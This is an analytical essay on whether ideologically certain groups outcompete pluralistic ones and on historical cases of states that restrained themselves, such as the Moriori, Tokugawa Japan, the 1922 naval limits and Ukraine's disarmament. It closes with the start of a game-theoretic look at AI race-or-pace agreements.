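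Jervis did not think this made the distinction useless. Some things are clearly offensive or defensive even if nobody can draw an exact line between the two, and he suggests asking whether a weapon can keep an enemy out without helping its owner get in. A fixed fort mostly passes this test, as does an air filter. A vaccine passes if everyone has it, but a state that secretly vaccinated its own people could release the disease on others, much as a criminal can use a bulletproof vest. For tools like that, who gets them and when may matter more than what they do. A company that gives the maintainers of important software a new flaw-finding model a few months before anyone else favors defense, even though the model is just as useful for attack.

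A modest shift toward defense could even make armed states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the balance is intermediate, because deterring an attack takes many weapons and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. If that is right, states that start from a strong offensive advantage and improve their defenses only partly could pay for bigger arsenals and risk longer wars. The model has little bearing on vaccines or air filters, which nobody has to buy in competition with a neighbor.

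## Whether ideologically certain groups outcompete pluralistic ones

The selection argument assumes that value-confident groups gain influence and keep it. If they instead tend to break up, win few converts or lose their wars, a cautious society can get by with weaker defenses against them. There is plenty of evidence on this, but hardly any of it measures doubt about values directly. Researchers have mostly compared strict religious groups with lenient ones, and dictatorships with democracies, but most citizens of a democracy may feel quite sure of their own values even though they are free to disagree.

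A group can gain on its rivals by keeping its members, converting outsiders or defeating its enemies, and may be good at only one of these. The Amish, a strict Christian community in North America, keep most of their children in the church, convert almost nobody and refuse to fight.

### Why strict churches hold on to people

In the 1960s liberal Protestant churches in the United States were losing members while conservative ones grew. Dean Kelley, a researcher at the National Council of Churches, argued in 1972 that strict churches were stronger because they gave people more meaning. According to the sociologist Steve Bruce, Kelley's "strong" churches demanded sacrifice, disciplined their members and held their ideology as absolute, while his "weak" ones were relativist and encouraged dialogue.

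The economist Laurence Iannaccone gave a different explanation, one that doesn't depend on certainty, in "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994). Members of a church produce most of its benefits together, such as good singing or help in a crisis, so people can enjoy them while contributing little. Rules that require odd clothing or ban alcohol make life outside the group harder, which drives these free riders away.

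Suppose a church has 100 members, and each gets a benefit equal to the average number of hours that members give it per week. Fifty people give 10 hours and fifty give 2, so everyone's benefit is 6. The church then introduces bans that reduce a committed member's benefit by 2 and a half-hearted member's by 11, because half-hearted members have more of a life outside the church. The half-hearted members leave, which halves the size of the church but raises the average to 10. Those who stay now get 10 − 2 = 8, so they are better off than before.

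Ferguson (2014), in *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, found support for a limit on how much strictness helps a church. Iannaccone had expected diminishing returns, while Kelley thought stricter churches were always stronger. Ferguson used one national survey to learn what different kinds of Protestants thought about drinking and premarital sex, and another to see which congregations were growing. Prohibitions helped a congregation grow only if they matched what its likely members already wanted. Liberal Protestants, for example, felt much the same about alcohol as people with no religion, so a liberal church had nothing to gain by banning it.

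Strictness can also make a group poorer. In a simulation by the economist Michael Makowsky, greater sacrifice led members to contribute more but made them less productive outside the group and deterred wealthier people. Moderate groups balanced these effects best and came to dominate the population.

### Communes that lasted and communes that failed

Communes are a harder test, because members who lose faith can leave and take their labor with them. An older study by Karen and Edward Stephan of 143 American communes founded between 1776 and 1900 found that 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. That is equivalent to about 5 percent of religious communes and 16 percent of secular ones failing each year.

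Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied the demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes made on their members, such as giving up certain foods, possessions or contact with outsiders. They tested the idea that burdensome demands signal commitment because only committed people will accept them. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but greater demands did not help secular communes last.

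This weakens the claim that certainty itself wins, because many secular communes had founders with complete faith in a social theory. Robert Owen's New Harmony, in Indiana, broke down after about two years. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) describes one explanation, from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Members of secular communes can see whether they are getting the better life on earth they were promised, while religious communes can postpone the reward to the next life, which members can't check.

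Bader and colleagues also tested whether the religious advantage still holds. They traced what had happened by 2000 to 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory. About 86 percent of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. But once they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other factors, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving, and doubling a commune's membership raised its odds by nearly 40 percent.

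The study's conclusion that religion has no simple, direct effect on communes' survival is a little stronger than its data justify. Even with the controls, religious communes had about 1.5 times the odds of surviving of other communes. Missing data had cut the sample to 233, too few to tell an effect of that size from chance. Controlling for age may also hide part of the effect, since religious communes could be older because they survive better. The directory also leaves out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, who are among the strictest and longest-lasting communal groups. Still, the result shows that ordinary assets like land and members can matter at least as much as belief.

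### Religious birth rates

A group whose children stay in it can grow without converting anyone. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that strict religious groups would grow this way until they reversed the decline of religion in the West. He called this kind of growth "grow-your-own-fundamentalism" in an interview with Beliefnet.

Roughly, each generation of such a group is larger than the last by a factor of

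(children per couple × share who stay) / 2.

If couples in a group have six children and 15 percent of those children leave, the group grows by a factor of 2.55 each generation. If 24 percent leave, it still grows by a factor of 2.28. But if couples have 2.5 children, the group shrinks when more than a fifth of the children leave.

The Amish are close to the first case. A commenter on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* (Juniewicz, 2022) quotes estimates that Amish families average more than six children and that 10 to 15 percent of young people leave, down from 18 to 24 percent in the past. The Amish population grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013 and around 400,000 in 2024.

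Few other groups have done this well. Isabel Juniewicz checked Kaufmann's predictions and agreed that religious people have more children, but found much weaker evidence that those children stay in the religion. Birth rates among evangelicals, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons in the United States had fallen, and more of their young people were leaving. The main exceptions were the Amish and similar groups, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. The Haredim are growing fast, and Israel's statistics bureau projected that they would be about 40 percent of the country's Jews in 2065. That is lower than an earlier projection, repeated in The American Interest's *Why Do Godders Have So Many Kids* (2011), that they would be a majority by 2050.

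In France, which has the longest record, secular districts began having smaller families in the 1700s, yet secularism kept spreading for more than two centuries because enough children of religious families became secular. The gap in birth rates between religious and nonreligious Americans has recently widened, but only because nonreligious people's rates have fallen faster. Christianity Today's *Baby Blues* (2022) calculated that at current rates most American religious communities would shrink by more than half within three generations. In *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*, Kaufmann now expects the United States to keep secularizing until around 2050 and then level off.

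Even the successful groups grow slowly compared with how fast the technologies in this debate are developing. If the Amish doubled every 20 years, they would need almost two centuries to match today's population of the United States. Juniewicz points out that current birth rates hardly matter if AI transforms the world within a decade or two.

### How a committed minority can change a convention

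Beliefs can spread much faster through conversion than through births. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, players paired off, looked at a picture of a stranger's face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name.

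The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. When they made up less than about a quarter of a group, almost nobody else changed. At about a quarter or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the group adopted the new name.

A quarter can be enough because players can only go by their recent experience. A player who meets people at random does better with the old name until half of them have switched, but may switch sooner after a run of partners who use the new one. Suppose people copy whatever most of their last five partners did. If 25 percent of the group are committed to the new name, a player has about a 10 percent chance of having met at least three of them in the last five rounds, compared with less than 1 percent if 10 percent are committed. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely, so a modest increase in the minority can decide the outcome.

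In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported a similar game with language models. Copies of a model, in populations of 24 to 200, met in pairs, with a short memory and no view of the whole population. They also settled on shared names, and a committed minority could again overturn the result. The size the minority needed to be depended on the model and on the name it was trying to replace. Populations often favored particular names even though single copies showed no such preference, so a minority could be helped or hindered by a bias that nobody had designed.

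### Why a creed is harder to tip than a name

The players in these games did not care which name won. They only wanted to match. Suppose matching a partner is worth 1, and keeping the old practice is worth an extra *v* because people value it for itself. If a fraction *q* of their partners have switched, the old practice is worth (1 − *q*) + *v* and the new one is worth *q*. People then switch only when

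*q* > (1 + *v*)/2.

If *v* is 0, they switch once half of their partners have, and if *v* is 0.5, they switch once three-quarters have. If *v* is 1 or more, they never switch, even if all their partners have. Many people's religion or basic moral commitments are probably like this last case. People may also adopt a convention in public while keeping their own beliefs, so a minority that changes public behavior has not necessarily changed anyone's values.

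The experiments also had only one committed minority at a time. In a society with several, each may stop the others from reaching the threshold. People can be committed to a cause without holding a dogmatic creed, as when they campaign stubbornly for free speech or religious toleration.

Deep conversion does happen, usually over generations. Stark estimated in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that the number of Christians grew from about 1,000 in the year 40 to nearly 34 million in 350, which required growth of only 40 percent per decade. He thought the religion spread mainly through friends and relatives. The economists Gordon Hanson and Chong Xiang report that Christian churches outside the Catholic, Orthodox and Anglican traditions grew from 8 to 18 percent of Latin America's population between 1970 and 2005, and from 18 to 30 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Pentecostal churches, many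 of them strict, were an important part of that growth.

But one of the largest recent shifts was away from religious affiliation. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults with no religious affiliation rose from 16 percent in 2007 to 29 percent in 2023–24, although it has been fairly stable since about 2020. Most of those people left a disciplined movement rather than joining one, and leaving takes much less commitment than converting.

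### Fighters who will not bargain

The anthropologist Scott Atran calls people "devoted actors" if they hold some values sacred, refusing to trade them for money or comfort, and feel completely at one with a group that shares those values. In 2017 Ángel Gómez, Atran and colleagues reported on interviews with combatants in Iraq, most of them fighting against the Islamic State, and on online studies of people in Spain. Those most willing to fight and die put their sacred values above even their families. They also thought an enemy's "spiritual strength" mattered more than its weapons or numbers.

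Such commitment can win battles. In June 2014 perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took Mosul from a much larger government force, whose soldiers mostly fled. A shared creed also makes a group easier to coordinate and less expensive to run, because members who agree on the goal need fewer orders and less pay.

The studies measured what people said they would sacrifice, and to some extent what they had done, but not which side won. Several of the most devoted groups were fighting the Islamic State, including Kurdish forces who wanted a homeland. Devotion to a nation or to comrades can apparently produce much of the same effect as religious certainty. The Islamic State had also made many enemies. A coalition of more than 70 countries formed against it, and by March 2019 it had lost the last of its territory in Iraq and Syria.

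### Whether democracies win their wars

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam made the best-known case for the other side in *Democracies at War* (2002). They examined wars between states from 1816 to 1987 and left out draws.

| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |

Reiter and Stam think elected leaders choose their wars carefully because voters punish defeat and open debate exposes bad plans. They also think soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle.

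Michael Desch objected that the list of victories makes democracies look better at war than they were. Many of the winning democracies were far richer or stronger than their opponents, and several won in alliances where others did much of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army in the Second World War. Desch concluded that, without these cases, a country's type of government hardly affects whether it wins.

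Alexander Downes (2009) found that Reiter and Stam's result, that democracies are more likely to win wars, depended on how they classified states and outcomes. They had treated states that joined a war already under way as if they had started it or been its target. When Downes put these states in their own category and counted draws as an outcome, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether or not they had started the war. He also cited Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam despite serious doubts about winning, partly because he feared that backing down would hurt him politically at home.

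These criticisms leave little support for a general democratic advantage in battle, but they don't show that dictatorships fight better, which the selection argument would require if it relied on military history. Wealth and allies explain much of who wins, so it matters which societies are better at getting them.

### Democracy and economic growth

Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 in "Democracy Does Cause Growth" (2019). Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, and in a simple before-and-after comparison, the recovery would look like an effect of democracy. The researchers therefore compared countries with similar recent economic histories. They also used waves of democratization in neighboring countries to isolate transitions to democracy that a country's own economy had not caused.

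"Democracy Does Cause Growth" found that democratization raised income per person by about 20 percent after 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The effect levels off, so it is closer to a one-time gain than a permanent increase in the growth rate. Likely reasons include that new democracies invested more, sent more children to school and had less unrest.

The comparison is between democracies and all other governments, many of which were corrupt rather than ideological. It also describes the average country, and China grew faster under one-party rule than almost any democracy ever has. But China's fastest growth came after its leaders loosened their doctrine and began trying out markets region by region.

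### What certainty costs

China before those reforms shows how a doctrine can stop people from correcting mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests because the official line required them, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong removed him. The famine killed tens of millions of people.

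Groups that treat small differences of belief as betrayal also tend to split. The Islamic State began as a branch of al-Qaeda, which disowned it in 2014, and the two then fought each other in Syria. Pluralistic societies have bitter disputes too, but losing one usually doesn't mean leaving or being killed.

Some confident groups survive by compromising. The Mormon church officially gave up polygamy in 1890, after the American government moved to seize its property. It kept its organization and most of its doctrine, and grew from fewer than 200,000 members to more than 17 million. Selection may therefore favor groups that sound certain but can change their minds under pressure, which would make a winning group less likely to still have the values it started with.

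Ideologically certain groups can also be peaceful, as the Amish and the Hutterites are, and pluralistic ones can be aggressive. Britain and France had elected parliaments and lively public debate while they built two of the largest empires in history. The success of pluralistic states is poor evidence that restraint is an advantage, because many of them showed little restraint.

### What would remain if machines did the work

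People sometimes answer the selection argument by pointing to the past century, in which liberal democracies outlasted fascism and Soviet communism. As Carlsmith warned, that is a very small sample. The main contests were two world wars and the Cold War, and the United States, with its huge economy and an ocean on each coast, was on the winning side each time. Even if the three had been independent coin tosses, that side would have had a one in eight chance of winning them all.

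Those contests also depended on human soldiers and workers. If machines replaced both, several of the advantages on each side would disappear.

Automation would remove much of the advantage that groups sure of their values get from their members' devotion. Robots do not desert, so a government unsure of its values could field an army as steadfast as the Islamic State's. Large families would give a group little advantage over rivals whose factories could double their output in a year. A group whose machines did the work would also have less need for strict rules to drive out free riders.

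Democracies might lose more. Educated workers and soldiers who think for themselves would no longer give them an edge. Voters without children at the front might also let their leaders start wars less carefully, and careful choice of wars was half of Reiter and Stam's explanation for democratic victories.

The ability to notice mistakes should still matter, but AI might make dictatorships better at it. Mao's officials hid bad news because they were afraid, whereas an AI adviser would have no career or family to protect. A ruler could lose this advantage by training the adviser to defend the official creed. Democracies could also become worse at noticing mistakes if each party had AI that told its supporters what they wanted to hear.

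Persuasion could become much easier. A movement may need decades to recruit a quarter of a population, but anyone who controlled a quarter of the AI agents in a network could create a committed minority in a day. That would favor whoever owned the most computing power, whether or not they had firm beliefs.

The habit of uniting against an aggressor doesn't depend on human labor, so it might last longest. But coalitions take time to win. The one against the Islamic State needed almost five years to retake the territory the group held, and a rival whose economy doubled every year could be far too strong by then.

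## What happened to states that restrained themselves

A society that has given up some means of competing may not last until a coalition forms to help it. Several states and peoples have given up a weapon, most of their foreign contacts, or killing altogether, with very different results.

| Who held back | What they gave up | Did rivals give it up too? | Other defenses they kept | What rivals did | What followed |
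|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori, until 1835 | Killing | No | None | Invaded | Enslavement and near-extinction |
| Tokugawa Japan, 1630s to 1853 | Most foreign contact, free manufacture of guns | Only inside Japan | An outdated army | Forced ports open | Unequal treaties, then fast recovery |
| Naval powers, 1922 to 1936 | Part of their battleship fleets | Yes | Smaller navies, all their industry | Japan withdrew | War, which Japan lost |
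| United States, from 1969 | Biological weapons | Only on paper | Nuclear and conventional forces | The Soviet Union cheated | No lasting Soviet advantage |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Nuclear weapons on its soil | No | A weak conventional army | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 | Loss of territory, but not of independence |
| Switzerland, since 1815 | Alliances and wars of choice | No | A large army | Planned an invasion in 1940 | No invasion |

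### The Moriori law against killing

The Moriori had settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of mainland New Zealand, by around 1500. After fighting broke out among them, a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade murder and cannibalism. According to *Moriori* (Davis and Solomon, 2009), he also cursed anyone who disobeyed, saying their bowels would rot. Men could still settle a quarrel by fighting with staffs, but they had to stop at first blood.

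This worked for 24 generations, while everyone on the islands kept the law and almost nobody else came. In the early 1800s sealing and whaling ships began to visit, and their Māori crewmen took news of the islands home. Two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, decided to move there. They had already left their own lands during the Musket Wars, in which tribes raced to get European guns. According to *Chatham Islands*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, a European ship carried them across in two trips. About 470 people landed on November 17, 1835, most of them sick, and about 430 more on December 5. The Moriori nursed the newcomers back to health.

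When the newcomers turned hostile, 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one, according to Te Ara's *The British*. The elders prevailed, arguing that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from European diseases, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. In 1870 a court awarded 97.3 percent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, most of whom had already returned to the mainland.

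Fighting might not have saved the Moriori, because the invaders had muskets and long experience of war. The Moriori's best chance was probably in the 18 days between the two landings, when they outnumbered the sick newcomers by almost four to one but did not yet know that they were enemies.

This case supports the selection argument more strongly than any other, but the Moriori elders refused to fight because they were certain of their values, not because doubt led them to put off a choice. The Moriori also survived as a people. They signed a settlement of their historical claims with the New Zealand government in 2020, and it took legal effect in 2022, as National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports.

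### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the armies fighting a long civil war. After Tokugawa Ieyasu won that war in 1600, his government restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops. In the 1630s his successors forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, but kept limited trade with the Dutch, the Chinese and a few neighbors.

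Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this history famous. It presents Japan as an advanced society that chose to turn away from a powerful weapon. Perrin attributed this partly to the samurai's love of swords and their dislike of a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained warrior.

Historians have objected that Japan never gave up guns. Regional lords kept them in their arsenals, and the government used them against rebels at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes farmers commonly using them against boar and deer. Armies wanted fewer guns mainly because the wars had ended. Japan did largely stop improving its guns, and the limits on making them also helped the Tokugawa keep other lords weak. The policy is therefore more like what a singleton might do inside its own borders than like one competitor holding back among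 equals.

No foreign power held back in the meantime. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan with four warships, two of them steam-powered. Most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, fired with a burning cord, much as they had been in the 1600s. Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854 and got a treaty that opened two ports. Further treaties in 1858 took away Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

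The Tokugawa government fell in 1868. Its successors copied foreign industry and weapons so quickly that Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Two centuries of falling behind had led to about 50 years of unequal treatment. But the old order did not recover, and in 1876 the new government forbade most samurai to wear their swords in public. Japan's history therefore offers some comfort to a cautious actor that cares about its independence, but not to one that cares about a particular way of life.

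### The naval limits of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another race to build battleships. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in a treaty that scrapped or canceled dozens of ships and stopped most new construction for ten years. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

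Many Japanese officers had wanted 70 percent of the American total and resented getting only 60. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted the lower figure because he thought Japan could not win an arms race against a far richer country. The navy was already taking about a third of the national budget. Restraint on both sides probably left Japan with a better ratio than open competition would have.

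Opponents of naval limits gained power in Japan during the 1930s. In December 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Restraint left the United States weaker at the start of its war with Japan. In the Washington Naval Treaty, it had promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines, which Japan captured in 1942, and for years it had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed. But the treaty did not limit shipyards or steelworks. In 1940 Congress approved a 70 percent increase in the navy, and the United States had an economy at least five times the size of Japan's to pay for it. Japan's early lead lasted only months. If Japan had had the larger economy, its withdrawal from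 the treaty could have been much more dangerous.

### Biological weapons and Soviet cheating

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any other country had agreed to do the same. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. According to Nixon's speechwriter William Safire, the president reasoned that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway. American officials also feared that further research would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

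The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. It then greatly expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian research. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the program's full scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the program in 1992.

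The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale and kept the program mostly secret for well over a decade. The program still did not let it dominate anyone, because the United States could have destroyed the country in response to any attack. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for other reasons. The United States lost little influence through its restraint, but it relied on a nuclear arsenal that few restrained actors have. The secret program was also dangerous in itself, since an escape of smallpox would have been much harder to contain than one of anthrax.

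### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and several thousand smaller ones were in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine's engineers might eventually have taken control of the weapons, but the country could not easily maintain the warheads, and its economy was collapsing.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might try to reconquer the country. Steven Miller replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that trying to keep one would make Ukraine less safe. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in return for fuel for its power stations, financial help and political promises. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against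 it. None promised to fight for Ukraine if another broke its word. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Mearsheimer was right about the danger from Russia, but nobody knows whether Ukraine could have kept its nuclear weapons long enough to make them usable. If it had tried, Russia might have attacked sooner, and Western governments might have withheld recognition and aid.

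Ukraine's conventional army made a large difference. In March 2014 its acting defense minister said that only about 6,000 soldiers were ready to fight, and Russia took Crimea almost without resistance. In 2022, after eight years of rebuilding, the army stopped Russia's advance on Kyiv. Russia still held about a fifth of the country in 2025, but it had not destroyed the Ukrainian state.

Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet nuclear weapons and received similar promises on the same day as Ukraine. People who cite Ukraine as proof that disarmament invites attack seldom mention Kazakhstan, which Russia has not invaded. Russia has not invaded Belarus either, though Belarus has become heavily dependent on it.

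### Swiss armed neutrality

European governments recognized Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815. The Swiss gave up alliances and wars of choice, but they kept an army. In 1939 they called up about 430,000 soldiers from a population of just over 4 million.

German officers drew up plans to invade Switzerland in 1940, but Germany never attacked. The Swiss commander, Henri Guisan, withdrew most of the army to the Alps and prepared to destroy the railway tunnels that linked Germany to Italy. An invader could have taken the cities but would have lost the tunnels, which were much of the reason to invade.

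The Swiss also made themselves useful to Germany. They sold it weapons, let its trains through and bought gold from its central bank, including gold Germany had looted. They turned away thousands of refugees, many of them Jews. Neutrality kept their institutions intact, but it involved moral compromises that a group trying to protect its values might find very serious.

Belgium was neutral and armed too, with about 600,000 soldiers in May 1940, and it surrendered in 18 days. It had no Alps to retreat to, and it lay on the German army's route into France.

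### How often states have died

Many states that lost their independence were in Belgium's position. Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, about 43 states disappeared, an average of one every three years. The world then had a third as many states as it has now, so the same risk per state today would mean losing about one a year. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

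Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. States caught between two rivals were much more likely to die. Each rival would be content to leave such a buffer state alone if the other did, but neither can commit to doing so, and each fears that the other will take it first. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, but here a third country suffers for it. The buffer state cannot solve the problem by restraining itself, because the rivals fear each other rather than the buffer state.

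Commercial treaties gave little protection. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European empires were more likely to take over African and Asian states that had signed commercial treaties with them than states where they had opened embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with several Indian states but never sent them diplomatic missions, and it later conquered them.

About half of the states that died violently have since come back, including Poland, which disappeared in 1795 and returned in 1918. If a quarter of states died violently and half of those returned, violence permanently eliminated only about one state in eight. Nationalist resistance to the occupier is an important predictor of which states return, but a conqueror with an automated army might have less to fear from it.

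### Conquest since 1945

Violent state death has almost stopped since the Second World War. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within months. Fazal credits a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter. Many newly independent countries adopted it too. African governments agreed to keep the borders that colonial powers had drawn. Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council in 2022 that they did so "not because our borders satisfied us" but for the sake of peace.

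The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that the norm is the main reason states hold back from conquest. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had recognized. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, and they increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. If a norm were protecting territory, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that states hold back mostly because of the risk of war. Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's summary, *Dan Altman* (2026).

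The land that states seize is often worth little. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that many seizures since 1945 were driven by officers who wanted to advance their careers and be seen to act. A cautious state therefore cannot count on being left alone just because it owns nothing valuable, and it would be wise to station a few soldiers even in places that hardly seem worth guarding.

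Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an outlier because it was an attempt to take a whole country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that if Russia keeps some of the territory, especially with international recognition, other powers may be tempted to seize territory too. In *Holding the World Together?* (2025), Kenneth Schultz is less worried about most borders. Schultz estimates that 80 percent of neighboring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least 20 years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7 percent, have a current dispute that has involved military threats or force in the past two decades. New disputes are extremely rare once a border has been quiet for 20 years.

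Schultz also discusses economic reasons for the decline. Industry and trade have made land less important to wealth, and modern weapons have made wars over it more destructive. If these are the main reasons, restrained states have been safe partly because their neighbors had little to gain, and that could change. Schultz's example is climate change, which could make fertile land and fresh water scarce enough to fight over.

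The norm also had a drawback, because rulers who did not fear invasion had less need to build a working state. In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself because he did not need a strong army to hold the borders.

### How often coalitions stop a would-be hegemon

A restrained state can also hope that others will join together against any power that threatens them all. Many political scientists have treated this pattern as close to a law, with good support from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

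The record elsewhere is much worse. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains eight case studies of ancient or non-European systems. Again and again, one state came to dominate the others. The cases include the Middle East under Assyria from 900 to 600 BCE, India from about 600 to 232 BCE, the rise of Rome, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

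Suppose a rising power threatens ten states, each of which would lose something worth 100. A state that joins a coalition gives up 15 and raises the chance of stopping the threat by 10 percentage points. Joining therefore gains it only 10 on average, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would give up 15 to save 100. Kaufman and colleagues describe several things that make this worse. States are often unsure which power is the real threat, and an ambitious power can buy some of them off. They may also fail to copy a rival's successful reforms because powerful people at home would lose from them.

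In ancient China, the state of Qin used bribes and separate deals to divide its rivals, then conquered the last six of them between 230 and 221 BCE. Its dynasty collapsed within 15 years, and the harshest version of its doctrine was also short-lived, but its unification of China proved very hard to reverse. The Han dynasty soon took over the empire, and the defeated states never returned for long.

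How a leading power grows may also affect whether others resist. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied the past five centuries and found that coalitions often formed against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the strongest sea power. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, because it wanted markets more than its neighbors' territory. This weakens the case for expecting a coalition to stop a country that outgrows the world peacefully, as in Davidson's scenario, since that country would be much more like a sea power than like Napoleonic France.

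### What the record can support

The chosen cases probably make restraint look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 100 states hold back and rivals conquer ten of them. If historians write about all ten conquests but only one in ten of the 90 successes, readers will hear of ten failures and nine successes, and may conclude that restraint fails more than half the time. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons and did not, and hardly anyone writes about them.

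Weakness is also often described as restraint. Ukraine could not have used the missiles it gave up, and Japan could not have won the naval race it agreed to stop in 1922. What happened to them afterwards may be better evidence of the effects of weakness than of restraint. The American renunciation of biological weapons is a better example of restraint by a strong actor, but the United States kept other means of competing, as it did during its nuclear monopoly.

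The Moriori were keeping a sacred law, the Tokugawa wanted order, and the naval powers wanted to save money. None of them was mainly trying to leave a question about values open for later generations. The cases are evidence about what happens when an actor gives up some kind of power, whatever its reason, but they provide little evidence about whether people would use the time they gained to think more clearly.

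These cases best support the distinction between armed and unarmed restraint. The Moriori gave up every means of resisting and lost almost everything, while Switzerland and the United States gave up particular means but kept others that could inflict heavy losses on an attacker. Belgium's defeat shows that an army may not be enough. Ukraine also fits the distinction, since its army saved most of the country in 2022 but could not have defended it in 2014.

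In these cases, cheating on an agreement or withdrawing from it did not lead to lasting dominance. To dominate, a state would have needed the forbidden weapon to defeat whatever the other side had kept, and to do so before the other side could catch up. Soviet anthrax could not cancel out American missiles, and Japan could not build warships as fast as the United States. An actor that gives up something more decisive than biological weapons or battleships has less reason to be reassured, particularly if a rival could turn a few months of secret progress into a permanent lead.

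## Agreements that could restrain everyone

A few months of secret progress are less dangerous if every competitor has agreed to hold back and can check that the others are doing so. How long such an agreement lasts depends on what each side would gain by breaking it.

Suppose two powers must each choose whether to race or to pace, which means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than they could. Each power's payoffs are:

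| | If the other paces | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

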